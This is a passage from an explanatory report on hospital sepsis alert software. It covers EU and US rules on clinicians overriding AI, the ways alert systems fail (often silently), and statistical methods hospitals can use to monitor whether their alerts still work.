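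These duties do not yet apply to sepsis software. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. For medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale, the high-risk rules now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). The delay covers hospitals as well as manufacturers. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that both must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

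Many existing systems may not be covered by the rules even after August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system in use before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Separate provisions apply to systems intended for public authorities. Retraining a model might count as a significant change, but moving a threshold probably would not. The amended Act also limits some requirements where medical device law already gives equal protection, and the European Commission has until August 2027 to specify which. Alerts based entirely on fixed rules written by people, such as SIRS or qSOFA screens, probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

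### American bills on the right to override

No US federal law specifically gives clinicians a right to override AI. Markey introduced the Right to Override Act in October 2025, according to LegisTrack's *Right to Override Act*. In May 2026 the bill was still in a Senate committee with no vote scheduled, according to ModernAction's *Right to Override Act*.

The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the software's output. Employers would have to permit one "in a timely manner" when a clinician, acting within her scope of practice, judges it appropriate for the patient. They could not dismiss, demote or discipline her for it, or give her a worse schedule. Fines for breaking the employment rules could reach $76,987 for a first violation and ten times as much for repeated ones, and clinicians could also sue. The bill does not specify how quickly a second clinician must respond or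 what care must continue, so hospitals would have to decide this themselves.

California came closer to creating such a right when its legislature passed AB 2575, which would have barred employers from retaliating against staff for overriding or relying on clinical software. The bill would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing in court that they were not liable because a clinician had failed to override a wrong output. Without these protections, a nurse could be disciplined for overriding the software or blamed for not overriding it. A source quoted in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine* calls this a "double bind".

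Hospitals feared that the bill would protect bad decisions, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* describes it as preventing a hospital from acting against a worker even when a patient is harmed. The April version was narrower, prohibiting retaliation based "solely" on an override and leaving intact the worker's duty to meet the standard of care. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), legislators added this wording after a state licensing board's committee discussed whether an earlier draft would shield workers from professional accountability.

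Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he called the compromise standard, "solely based on", impractical and objected that the labour commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both objections have some merit. When a patient comes to harm after an override, an employer can nearly always say that it is punishing the clinician for the harm and not the override, and only someone with clinical knowledge can test that claim.

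On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires health facilities to take "reasonable steps" to preserve a licensed provider's ability to exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). That is a weaker duty than giving a doctor or nurse the final say, which is how KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) described the bill before he signed it. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that other states have also restricted autonomous clinical decisions by AI this year. Such laws limit what software may decide alone, which is different from protecting a nurse who disagrees with it.

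Another new California law, SB 947, may help nurses indirectly. From July 2027, it will prohibit employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone. If a hospital's software scored nurses on how often they followed the sepsis protocol, a manager would need other evidence before punishing a nurse with a low score. It is less clear whether a hospital may still require a doctor's approval for every override. A nurse could argue that such a rule deprives her of independent judgement under AB 1979, and the hospital could reply that the doctor is exercising that judgement.

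## How do alert systems fail, and why does failure go unnoticed?

The table sorts the ways an alert system can fail by what staff see, because that largely determines how soon anyone reacts. A nurse who sees an alert she thinks is wrong can override it, but she cannot respond to an alert that never appears. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| What staff see | Typical cause | Example in an ICU | When staff would notice |
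|---|---|---|---|
| No system at all | Faulty update, power failure or cyberattack | The record system goes down at 3 a.m. | At once |
| A working system with old or missing data | A broken link to the laboratory, or a reading nobody entered | A reassuring score rests on yesterday's blood results. | Only if they check the age of the data |
| Fewer alerts, or none | A changed code or an edited rule | The laboratory renames its lactate test, and the rule no longer finds it. | After months or years, often by chance |
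| A flood of alerts | A software upgrade or a sudden change in patients | Nearly every patient triggers an alert. | Within hours or days |
| The usual number of alerts, but less accurate | Drift in patients, practice or data | More alerts go to patients recovering normally from surgery. | Possibly never, unless someone audits the alerts |

A failure is silent if it stops or degrades alerts without a sign that staff can see. Outages and floods of alerts are hard to miss, but old data, missing alerts and lost accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time.

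### No system at all

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers worldwide. Technicians had to repair each machine by hand. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) checked remotely whether hospitals' internet services were still responding. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including medical imaging, staff access to patient records and fetal monitoring. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

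The study mainly covered hospitals with Epic's record system, so some of them probably lost their sepsis alerts. However, the researchers did not measure sepsis care or any patient outcome, and they note a lack of generalisable evidence on how such outages affect patients. Scans from outside a hospital also cannot show whether staff inside could still use a system.

Ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays, can keep systems down for much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike failure, cites an average outage of more than 24 days when a successful attack forces a hospital off its systems. According to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, an attack in 2016 shut down Hollywood Presbyterian Hospital for 10 days, and another in 2021 disabled all clinical systems in Ireland's national health network. The ransomware studies that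 Tully and colleagues cite concern emergency department disruption, hospital admissions and cardiac arrests, which do not show whether patients with sepsis waited longer for antibiotics.

Even if a study found such a delay, it would be hard to attribute it to the missing alerts. In a full outage, doctors also lose laboratory results, earlier notes and electronic orders, which probably matter more for treating sepsis than an alert does. But staff at least know the system is down and can start screening patients by hand.

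An outage at one organization can cause a less obvious failure at another. During the CrowdStrike failure, several of the largest American laboratory companies had delays or could not process results. A hospital whose own computers were unaffected could therefore have been running a sepsis model without new blood results.

### Scores based on missing or old data

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model has a gap of this kind in its design. In Epic's own tests, its scores from the first hour of care varied too much to be reliable without a blood count. The gap is larger in hospitals that take longer to draw and process blood.

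Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, so the 60% sensitivity they reported applies only to the remaining cases. The last column of the table counts the excluded cases as missed.

| Health system | Sepsis cases in the first-hour gap | Share of all cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 30.1% | 42% |
| MetroHealth | 20.0% | 48% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 15.4% | 51% |
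| Emory | 9.8% | 54% |

Many of the excluded patients may have come to no harm from the gap, because someone who meets the criteria within an hour of arrival is often visibly ill, and staff may already be treating them. The gap mainly affects emergency departments, because most ICU patients have a recent blood count, although a patient transferred directly to an ICU from another hospital might not have one in the new hospital's record.

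A missing value is harder to notice when the patient still has a score. *Sepsis* (2025), an investigation by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes the care of a patient named Lorna on a hospital assessment unit in July 2024. The unit used NEWS2, a general warning score that adds up points for six vital signs and adds 2 more if the patient needs oxygen. At noon, a nurse recorded a total of 4 but left out the points for oxygen. The correct total of 6 would have led staff to call a doctor and check her every hour. They next measured her vital signs more than three hours later, when her score was 8. She received antibiotics that evening and died the next day. HSSIB did not set out to decide whether her death was preventable.

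The mistake was a human omission on paper, not a software fault. The unit's handheld devices normally calculate the total, which prevents errors of this kind, but software cannot score a sign that nobody enters. When Lorna later became confused, she was still scored as alert, so her total was 9 instead of 12. Most sepsis alerts in NHS hospitals are based on NEWS2, so a similar omission could stop an automatic alert from appearing.

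Links between computer systems can also break while both systems keep running. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes how electronic orders stopped filling in the infusion rate on hospital pumps. Early questions about recent software upgrades went unresolved until pump data showed more than 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 over the previous two months. The upgrades had caused the failures. Nurses could see this fault because they had to enter the rates themselves. A broken link between a laboratory and a sepsis model would create no extra work for nurses, so they would have less reason to notice it.

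An English case involves sepsis screening directly but is less clear-cut. Digital Health News' *Worcestershire Acute finds sepsis screening issues related to EPR* (2025) reports that a hospital trust had found sepsis screening "a challenge" since introducing a new record system. The trust identified problems with how the system captured patients' observations in real time. It called this a data management issue and said that mortality remained within the normal range. A normal death rate does not rule out delays in treatment, but the article does not establish that any alert failed.

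### Alerts that quietly stop

The best-documented silent malfunctions occurred at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and involved alerts other than sepsis alerts. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces two of them in detail.

One alert reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed, but nobody updated the alert's rule. The alert still worked for patients already taking the drug, because they kept the old code, but it failed for patients who started later. These new patients were not due a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year, so nothing looked wrong for the first year. The number of alerts then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. A researcher discovered the fault by chance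 in February 2013, when the alert did not appear during a demonstration. By then the system had failed to show about 9,800 alerts, or 29% of the expected number.

Another alert, for lead tests in two-year-olds, failed for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status, apparently by mistake, without specifying which answers should count, so no child could meet the rule. Similar alerts for children of other ages continued to work. Nobody had documented the change, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause. They estimated that about 177,000 alerts were missing, although many would have been repeats for the same child.

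Commercial record systems have similar faults. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, reviewed five years of data on 226 alerts in Epic's record system at Oregon Health & Science University. They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which users or analysts had noticed before. A flu vaccination reminder did not run for two winters because the analyst who usually switched it back on was on leave. Another alert stopped because it applied only to a clinic department that the hospital had closed in the software. The researchers could not explain nine other anomalies.

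These results amount to one confirmed malfunction per 173 years of running a single alert, or one per 53 years if all nine unexplained anomalies were also malfunctions. Any one alert is therefore unlikely to fail in a given year. A sepsis model may be more likely to fail, because it can depend on dozens of measurements whose codes may change.

Similar faults recur across hospitals and record systems. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) lists changed codes, software upgrades and problems moving alerts between computing environments. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases linked to the codes for how a patient receives a drug, such as by mouth or into a vein. Some of these faults produced false alerts, and others stopped correct ones.

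A literature search found no published case of a sepsis alert that silently stopped working. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because hospitals seldom publish reports of malfunctions. In 2016, Wright and colleagues found only two earlier reports of similar malfunctions in any kind of alert, both more than 20 years old. Yet 27 of the 29 hospital information officers who answered their survey had experienced at least one. The survey was small and unrepresentative, but it suggests that many more malfunctions occur than are published.

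A sepsis alert could fail much as the amiodarone reminder did. Suppose a laboratory gives its lactate test a new code. A fixed rule that uses the old code would stop counting high lactate, and a learned model might treat lactate as unmeasured. Patients with a fast pulse and low blood pressure could still trigger alerts, so the total number of alerts might fall only slightly. The missed patients would be those who would have triggered an alert only because of their lactate.

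Hospitals can also silence correct alerts through their own settings. Tuttle and colleagues modelled what happens when a hospital mutes repeat alerts from version 2 of Epic's model. The AUROC fell from an already low 0.62, when they judged each score separately, to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often have early false alerts, and the muting that follows can hide a correct alert closer to onset.

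### A flood of alerts

The Covid-19 pandemic led to a sharp rise in sepsis alerts even as the number of hospital patients fell. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* covers version 1 of Epic's model in four health systems. It applied the same threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table shows daily figures for the weeks around each hospital's first Covid-19 case.

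| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The increase was fairly consistent in larger hospitals and more variable in smaller ones.

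Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of their healthier patients. That would raise the share of patients with alerts, but not the number of alerts. If only patients without alerts had left, the 953 alerts would have come from about 14% of the remaining patients, not 21%. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients, from a model that worked less well on an unfamiliar disease, or from both. The study did not measure accuracy, so its results do not show how much each contributed. Even correct alerts may have been less useful than usual, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

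In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing such alert models there, said nurses reported that the rise in alerts "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. Alert numbers across the 24 hospitals were still rising then.

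The pause relieved the nurses, but it also stopped every correct alert, including those for patients with bacterial sepsis. The study does not report how those patients fared. A pause affects a bedside nurse in the same way as a failure of the alert system, except that the hospital chooses the pause and can warn her about it.

Software faults can also cause floods of alerts. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, an upgrade meant only to tidy the code produced 1.24 million reminders instead of the expected 381,000. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for a mammogram and a cholesterol test. Users complained immediately, and the hospital fixed the fault within a few days.

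A surge of false alerts can still be difficult to stop. When a server at the same hospital restarted, a drug database began returning no drugs for the antiplatelet group, which includes aspirin. The system then issued reminders to start an antiplatelet drug for patients with heart disease, even if they were already taking one. Users reported the problem almost at once, but the false reminders continued for 19 days.

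### The usual number of alerts, but less accurate

An alert system can also send a plausible number of alerts while more of them are for the wrong patients. Version 1 of Epic's model, for example, used antibiotics as an input. If surgeons began giving preventive antibiotics to more patients, those patients' scores could rise without a change in their sepsis risk. If another change lowered other patients' scores at the same time, the number of alerts might stay the same.

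None of the sepsis studies described here tracked one model's accuracy at the same hospital from year to year, so they do not show how fast such models deteriorate. The question matters for version 1 because it predates the pandemic and many organisations still use it.

Changes outside the software can also make an alert out of date. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists new clinical recommendations, workflows and hospital policies among the causes of malfunction. After a hospital adopts the revised SOFA score, a sepsis alert based on the original could still run exactly as designed, but the two scores might identify different patients as having sepsis.

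The number of alerts may not show that a system is failing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that version 1 flagged only 4.9% of encounters in two county emergency departments. That rate would hardly have seemed excessive, but the researchers concluded that the model caught too few sepsis cases to be useful. The model may never have worked well there, so its poor performance was not necessarily due to drift.

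The number of alerts can look normal even after a rule has changed. In Oregon in October 2010, someone edited an alert about antiplatelet drugs so that more drugs would suppress it. The number of alerts should have fallen, but it at least doubled from about 200 a month and later dropped to just below its old level. Kassakian and colleagues could not explain either change.

### Why silence is ambiguous

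When a nurse sees no alert, the patient may not have sepsis, or the model may have missed it. Someone may also have muted the patient's alerts, or the system may have stopped working. The screen can look the same in all of these cases.

*Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* describes how this ambiguity misled a clinician in the US veterans' health system. The clinician had chosen to be notified only of abnormal test results. One laboratory test had no cutoff for abnormal values, so the software did not flag an abnormal result or notify the clinician, who missed it.

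When a sepsis alert system stops working, the absence of an alert becomes less reassuring, but the change is too small for a nurse caring for a few patients at a time to detect. At Michigan, about 2% of the patients whom version 2 does not flag have sepsis. If the system stopped, no patient would have an alert, and about 4% of patients without one would have sepsis.

Individual nurses may also receive too few alerts to notice when they stop. In the two San Diego emergency departments that used COMPOSER, each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. If alerts reached nurses at random, about one nurse in five would receive none in a given month even when the system was working. The two departments together received about eight alerts a day, so a day without any would be a clear warning to anyone monitoring the total.

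Staff also have more reason to report false alerts than missing ones, because false alerts create work. A hospital that relies on complaints will therefore discover false alerts much sooner than missing ones. In Wright and colleagues' survey, 24 of the 29 information officers had learned of malfunctions from users, while only 6 had found any by reviewing alert performance reports. Complaints also may not reach the right people. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, users often knew about malfunctions that safety leaders and software developers had not heard of.

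Efforts to reduce alert fatigue can make a silent failure harder to notice. If an ICU has just raised its alert threshold, staff expect fewer alerts and may attribute a sudden drop to the new setting when the cause is a broken link to the laboratory.

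## How can a hospital tell that its alert system is working?

When no alerts arrive, staff cannot tell whether no patient has triggered one or the system has failed, so a hospital needs to check the system routinely. No single check is enough, because a model can run on time but use yesterday's blood results, or score every patient correctly while its messages go to a phone that nobody is carrying.

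The table lists eight proposed checks, roughly in the order in which data pass through the system. The times apply to a model that recalculates its scores every 15 minutes.

| Check | What it catches | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat signal | A crashed server or a stopped program | 15 to 30 minutes | Scores based on bad data |
| Age and completeness of inputs | A broken laboratory link or a renamed test | Hours | Values that are recent but wrong |
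| Test patient | An edited rule or an unannounced new version | The next test, perhaps hourly | Faults that affect only real patients' data |
| Delivery | Messages to an old phone or a nurse who has gone home | Minutes | Whether the recipient took the alert seriously |
| Distribution of scores | A lost input or a change in patients | Days | Errors that cancel out or affect few patients |
| Alert volume | Floods and large losses | Hours to weeks | The usual number of alerts for the wrong patients |
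| Staff response | Alerts that staff no longer see or believe | Weeks | Whether staff were right |
| Accuracy against later diagnoses | Drift and missed cases | Months | Sepsis that nobody diagnosed |

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends checking whether an algorithm ran at the right times, used the right inputs and followed its intended logic. It warns that without these checks, failures can spread quickly and unnoticed. The paper covers digital health programmes, not hospital alerts. The full set of checks in the table is a proposal.

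A heartbeat is a short message that software sends at fixed intervals to confirm that it is running. A separate computer should check for it and warn staff when it does not arrive, because a crash that stops the model could also stop warnings from the same machine. The message should include the work done, such as "03:15, scored 20 of 20 patients". If it shows only that the server is on, it will keep arriving after the scoring has stopped.

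Checks on the data entering the alert system work best across a whole unit. One ICU patient with an old blood count may not need a new one, but if none of the 20 patients has had a new laboratory result for several hours, the link to the laboratory has probably failed. The hospital can also track the share of patients with a recent value for each important test. If the laboratory renamed its lactate test, the share for lactate would drop to zero within a day or so, even if the number of alerts hardly changed.

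A test patient is a fictitious record in the live system whose readings should trigger an alert. If the system uses a machine-learning model, the hospital should also check the exact score. If the same readings produced a score of 47 last week and 41 today, someone has changed the model or its inputs. A second test patient, with normal readings, should never trigger an alert, and a third could be set up so that only her lactate puts her over the threshold.

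Testing with a fictitious patient can also miss faults. In Boston, a fictitious patient who still had the old drug code would have passed every test of the amiodarone reminder for years. The fictitious patient's laboratory results should therefore travel the same route as real ones, starting in the laboratory's own system. The hospital also has to keep fictitious patients out of its bed counts, bills and research data.

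### How long must a silence last?

If alerts arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of receiving none in a given period is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number for a period of that length. A hospital that averages 40 alerts a day averages 6.7 in four hours, so the chance of none in that time is about 0.1%. Four hours without an alert is therefore a good reason to suspect a fault.

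An ICU with 4 alerts a day averages only 0.67 in four hours, and the chance of none in that time is 51%. The probability of seeing no alerts would fall to 0.1% only after about 41 hours, and by then the unit would have changed shifts at least three times. An ICU therefore needs a heartbeat, a regular signal that the system is running, because alerts are too rare for staff to detect a failure quickly from their absence.

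Even the larger hospital should expect some false warnings. The 0.1% figure applies to one particular four-hour period, but software that monitors continuously checks about 40 gaps between alerts each day, and about once every 20 days one of them will last more than four hours by chance. Waiting for six hours of silence reduces false warnings to about one every 18 months, but a real failure then goes unnoticed for two hours longer.

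In practice, the rate of alerts varies over the day. Suppose the hospital's 40 daily alerts come at two an hour from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. and one an hour overnight. The chance of no alerts between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. is 1.8%, so a working system would send none in those four hours about once every 55 nights. The chance of none between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. is only 0.03%.

Alerts are also not independent, because one deteriorating patient can trigger several. If the 40 alerts came as 20 simultaneous pairs, the chance of seeing none in four hours would rise from 0.1% to 3.6%.

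### Control limits for daily volume

Control limits mark the range within which a count should nearly always stay if nothing has changed. Under the same two assumptions, the standard deviation of a daily count is the square root of its mean. If the mean is 40, the standard deviation is about 6.3, and limits three standard deviations either side of the mean run from 21 to 59. If the system is working normally, the daily count would fall outside these limits slightly less than once a year.

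For an ICU that averages 4 alerts a day, the same formula gives limits of −2 and 10. The lower limit is useless because a count can't be below zero. A day without alerts would also occur by chance about seven times a year. Weekly totals work better. With a mean of 28, the limits are 12 and 44, and a week without alerts would be a clear warning.

Counting alerts over longer periods also reveals partial failures sooner. Suppose a fault removes a fifth of the larger hospital's alerts, leaving 32 a day. The daily count would take about two months, on average, to fall below its lower limit of 21. But the weekly total would drop from 280 to about 224, with nearly a two-in-three chance of falling below its lower limit of 230 in the first week.

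Daily alert counts vary more when alerts come in clusters. If alerts came in pairs, the daily limits would be 13 and 67, and a hospital that used 21 and 59 would investigate many ordinary days. Basing the limits on the hospital's own records is safer, with each Monday compared with past Mondays and each night with past nights. The comparison period should stay fixed until someone deliberately changes it. The number of amiodarone reminders fell gradually, so limits recalculated every month from recent data would have fallen too.

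The total number of alerts can also stay steady while the number per patient changes. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the hospitals averaged about 920 alerts a day in the eight weeks before their first Covid-19 cases and 911 a day in the second week after. But by that second week the number of patients had fallen by about 16%, and the share with an alert had risen from 9% to 11%. The total did not clearly rise until the following week.

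### Why accuracy is hard to measure after launch

The hospital has to compare alerts with later diagnoses to find out whether the alerts flagged the right patients, and those diagnoses may not be available for days or weeks. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI, notes that reliable diagnoses are often late or impossible to obtain.

The hospital also needs many cases. If the PPV falls from 25% to 20%, the hospital must compare about 1,100 alerts from before the change with 1,100 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual level of statistical significance. Collecting the second group would take four weeks at 40 alerts a day and nine months at 4 a day.

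Treatment can make a correct alert look false. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before the patient's organs begin to fail, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) use a simulation, which their team first presented in *NEJM AI* in 2025, to estimate how much a model's measured performance could fall when clinicians act on its alerts and prevent harm. They used a published model that predicts deterioration on general wards. For flagged patients who had received no intervention, they set one probability that a clinician would now intervene and another that the intervention would prevent the harm. As both probabilities approached 100%, the model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model had not changed. Clinicians in the simulation had prevented harm in patients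 with high scores, so most of the remaining harm occurred in patients with low scores, and the model appeared to rank patients backwards.

No real sepsis alert leads to treatment that works every time, so 0.24 is an extreme case, but a smaller effect can still mislead. In the earlier hypothetical ICU, where the model flags 150 of 1,000 patients, prompt treatment might prevent sepsis in 20 of the 60 flagged patients who would otherwise have developed it.

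| | If the alerts had changed nothing | As the hospital records it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 60 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients with sepsis | 40 | 40 |
| PPV | 40% | 27% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% |

The alerts helped 20 patients, but the model appears to have deteriorated according to the hospital's figures. A committee that looked only at these figures might replace a useful system.

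For sepsis alerts, measured accuracy can also be too high, because the cultures and antibiotics that follow a false alert can make it look correct. A hospital therefore cannot assume it knows whether its measured accuracy is too high or too low.

Stable accuracy also doesn't prove that an alert system is safe. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients and still discriminate well between high and low risk after launch. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die, and doctors treat them less because of that prediction. If more of them then die, the model will look accurate.

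### Can hospitals correct the bias?

The most reliable method is to hide the alerts for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy in that group, as MetroHealth did for a few months in its trial. Ansari and colleagues object that hiding alerts becomes ethically difficult once clinicians rely on them. The objection carries less weight for a short test, because the evidence that alerts save lives is weak, but an ICU would learn little from a short test. An ICU that had 100 cases of sepsis a year and hid alerts for a tenth of its patients would have only about ten cases in a year from which to estimate sensitivity.

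Checking only untreated patients can give a biased result, because treated and untreated patients differ. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* uses TREWS as its example and attributes this bias to the model's influence on who receives antibiotics. In the hypothetical ICU, doctors might treat 45 of the 60 flagged patients with developing sepsis and 30 of the 90 without it. Only 15 of the 75 untreated flagged patients would then have developing sepsis, so the PPV would appear to be 20% when it was really 40%.

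Adding treatment as an input to the model can make the problem worse. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn that treatment predicts a bad outcome and raise the score of someone whom treatment has just protected.

Another proposal uses a cumulative sum, which adds up small differences between predicted and observed results and can signal a change in performance when the total crosses a limit. According to Ansari and colleagues, one version becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more. A second version works only if the treatment was not in use before the model arrived, so it cannot be used when the treatment is antibiotics for sepsis. Neither version estimates the size of the change.

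Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many patients would have had the outcome without the model. In the ICU example, the alerts reduced the share of patients with sepsis from 10% to 8%, an effect of −2 percentage points. The corrected PPV is

*observed PPV − (effect of the model ÷ share of patients flagged)*

or 27% + (2% ÷ 15%), which is 40%, the true value.

The hospital has to estimate the model's effect of −2 points because it cannot observe it directly. It estimates how well early treatment works and multiplies that by the share of patients treated early, before and after launch. Suppose early treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of every 100 patients who receive it, and the share who receive it rises from 10% to 20%. Early treatment then prevents 2 cases per 100 patients before launch and 4 afterwards, so the model's effect is 2 fewer cases per 100 patients.

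In a simulation of a million patients, this method closely estimated the model's true accuracy. Without it, the observed PPV had a relative error of about 65% when the model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points. But the simulation used the method's own assumptions, so the result shows that the mathematics works but not that the method would work in a hospital.

The method is not yet ready for an ICU to install. For sepsis, it depends on the effect of earlier treatment, which is one of the least certain numbers in the field. If treatment prevented 10 cases per 100 in the example instead of 20, the true PPV would be 33%, and the method would overstate it by nearly 7 percentage points. The method also handles only one prediction per patient or encounter, while a sepsis model may produce 96 scores a day.

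The share of unflagged patients who develop sepsis may be more useful in the meantime. It was 4.7% in both columns of the ICU example because the alerts changed treatment only for flagged patients. Ansari and colleagues show that alerts leave this share unchanged whenever a model affects care only through them. The share would change if the absence of an alert reassured staff and delayed treatment, but it would probably rise, so the hospital could still notice the problem.

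The hospital can supplement these figures by having clinicians read a random sample of records, including some from patients without alerts. Reviewers could judge whether each patient had signs of infection at the time of the score, regardless of what happened later. This work is slow because, if 4.7% of unflagged patients have sepsis, a reviewer who reads 100 of their records will find only about five missed cases.

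### Who receives a warning, and who can pause the system?

Before launch, an ICU should agree on the warning limits and on who receives the warnings, because a warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The limits below are examples for a 20-bed unit with about 4 alerts a day.

| Warning | Recipient | First action |
|---|---|---|
| No heartbeat for 30 minutes | On-call engineer and ICU charge nurse | Tell the unit and start the fallback |
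| No new laboratory results for the whole unit in 3 hours | On-call engineer and ICU charge nurse | Check the link and treat scores as out of date |
| Two failed test patients in a row | On-call engineer and named senior clinician | Decide whether to suspend alerts |
| An alert undelivered after 5 minutes | Charge nurse | Assess the patient and correct the contact list |
| More than 10 alerts in a day, or a weekly total outside 12 to 44 | Clinical informatics team | Look for changes in software or patients |
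| Twice the usual share of unflagged patients with sepsis over three months | Oversight committee | Review records and reconsider the threshold |

Both the charge nurse and the engineer need the most urgent warnings, because the engineer can repair the software but only the unit's staff can look for sepsis without it. Slower signals should not go to bedside staff, who already get enough messages.

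Engineers could also develop alert fatigue if they receive too many technical warnings. If the hospital tracks 30 independent inputs and each has a 1% chance of a false warning on any day, engineers will receive at least one false warning on about 26% of days. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes treating each check as a formal statistical test, which would let a hospital choose its rate of false warnings in advance. The paper describes the shortage of confirmed diagnoses as an open problem.

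*Organizational Responsibilities* (2025) recommends that anyone in a hospital's IT department have written instructions and authority to disable an AI system at any hour if there is a problem. It is one of the SAFER guides, which are voluntary self-assessments from ONC, the US government's health IT office.

That makes sense for an obvious technical fault, such as an alert for every patient in the building. But an engineer cannot judge whether a surge reflects bad data or an outbreak of infection. If a surge has no clear technical cause, the senior clinician responsible for the system should decide. If an engineer has to act first, she should phone that clinician and the affected units immediately.

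The hospital should also decide in advance what would justify pausing alerts, how long a pause can last without review, and what must happen before alerts resume. At a minimum, the system should pass its checks on the test patients, and someone should check recent scores for real patients, before alerts resume. Without such rules, the decision may depend on how many nurses complain, and few will complain when alerts are missing.

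An ICU should run its test patients after every change to the model, the record system or the laboratory's codes, whatever its regular testing schedule. Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes retesting AI devices at steadily longer intervals as long as they remain stable. This would reduce the work of checking for slow drift, but a laboratory can rename a test at any time, however stable the model has been.

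### Official guidance and actual practice

The SAFER guide recommends that hospitals evaluate AI on local data before routine use and periodically afterwards, and keep testing it in the live system. It also recommends logging each use with the software version, time, patient, responsible user, input data and output. An investigator could then tell whether a missed patient had a low score, missing data or an alert that nobody received.

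The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and CHAI, an industry coalition, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. The guidance recommends that hospitals name who is responsible for monitoring, confirm that tools use current data, and report continuing errors to managers and vendors. It recommends checking tools that drive clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. It also advises hospitals to settle monitoring duties when they negotiate a contract, and to make sure vendors tell them about updates that could require an extra check.

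Neither document specifies how often to test a sepsis alert or how large a drop in the number of alerts should trigger an investigation. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, calls for more research and guidance on how to monitor clinical AI in practice.

Most American hospitals that use predictive models seem to evaluate them in some way. Nong and colleagues' 2025 study in *Health Affairs* found that about 65% of hospitals used such models. Of these, 61% evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports that the figures come from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey.

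ONC compared that survey with the 2024 one. Its percentages for evaluation and monitoring cover only hospitals that used predictive AI.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using predictive AI | 66% | 71% |
| Evaluated any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Evaluated all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Evaluated any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluated all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
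| Evaluated or monitored any models after launch | Not asked | 79% |

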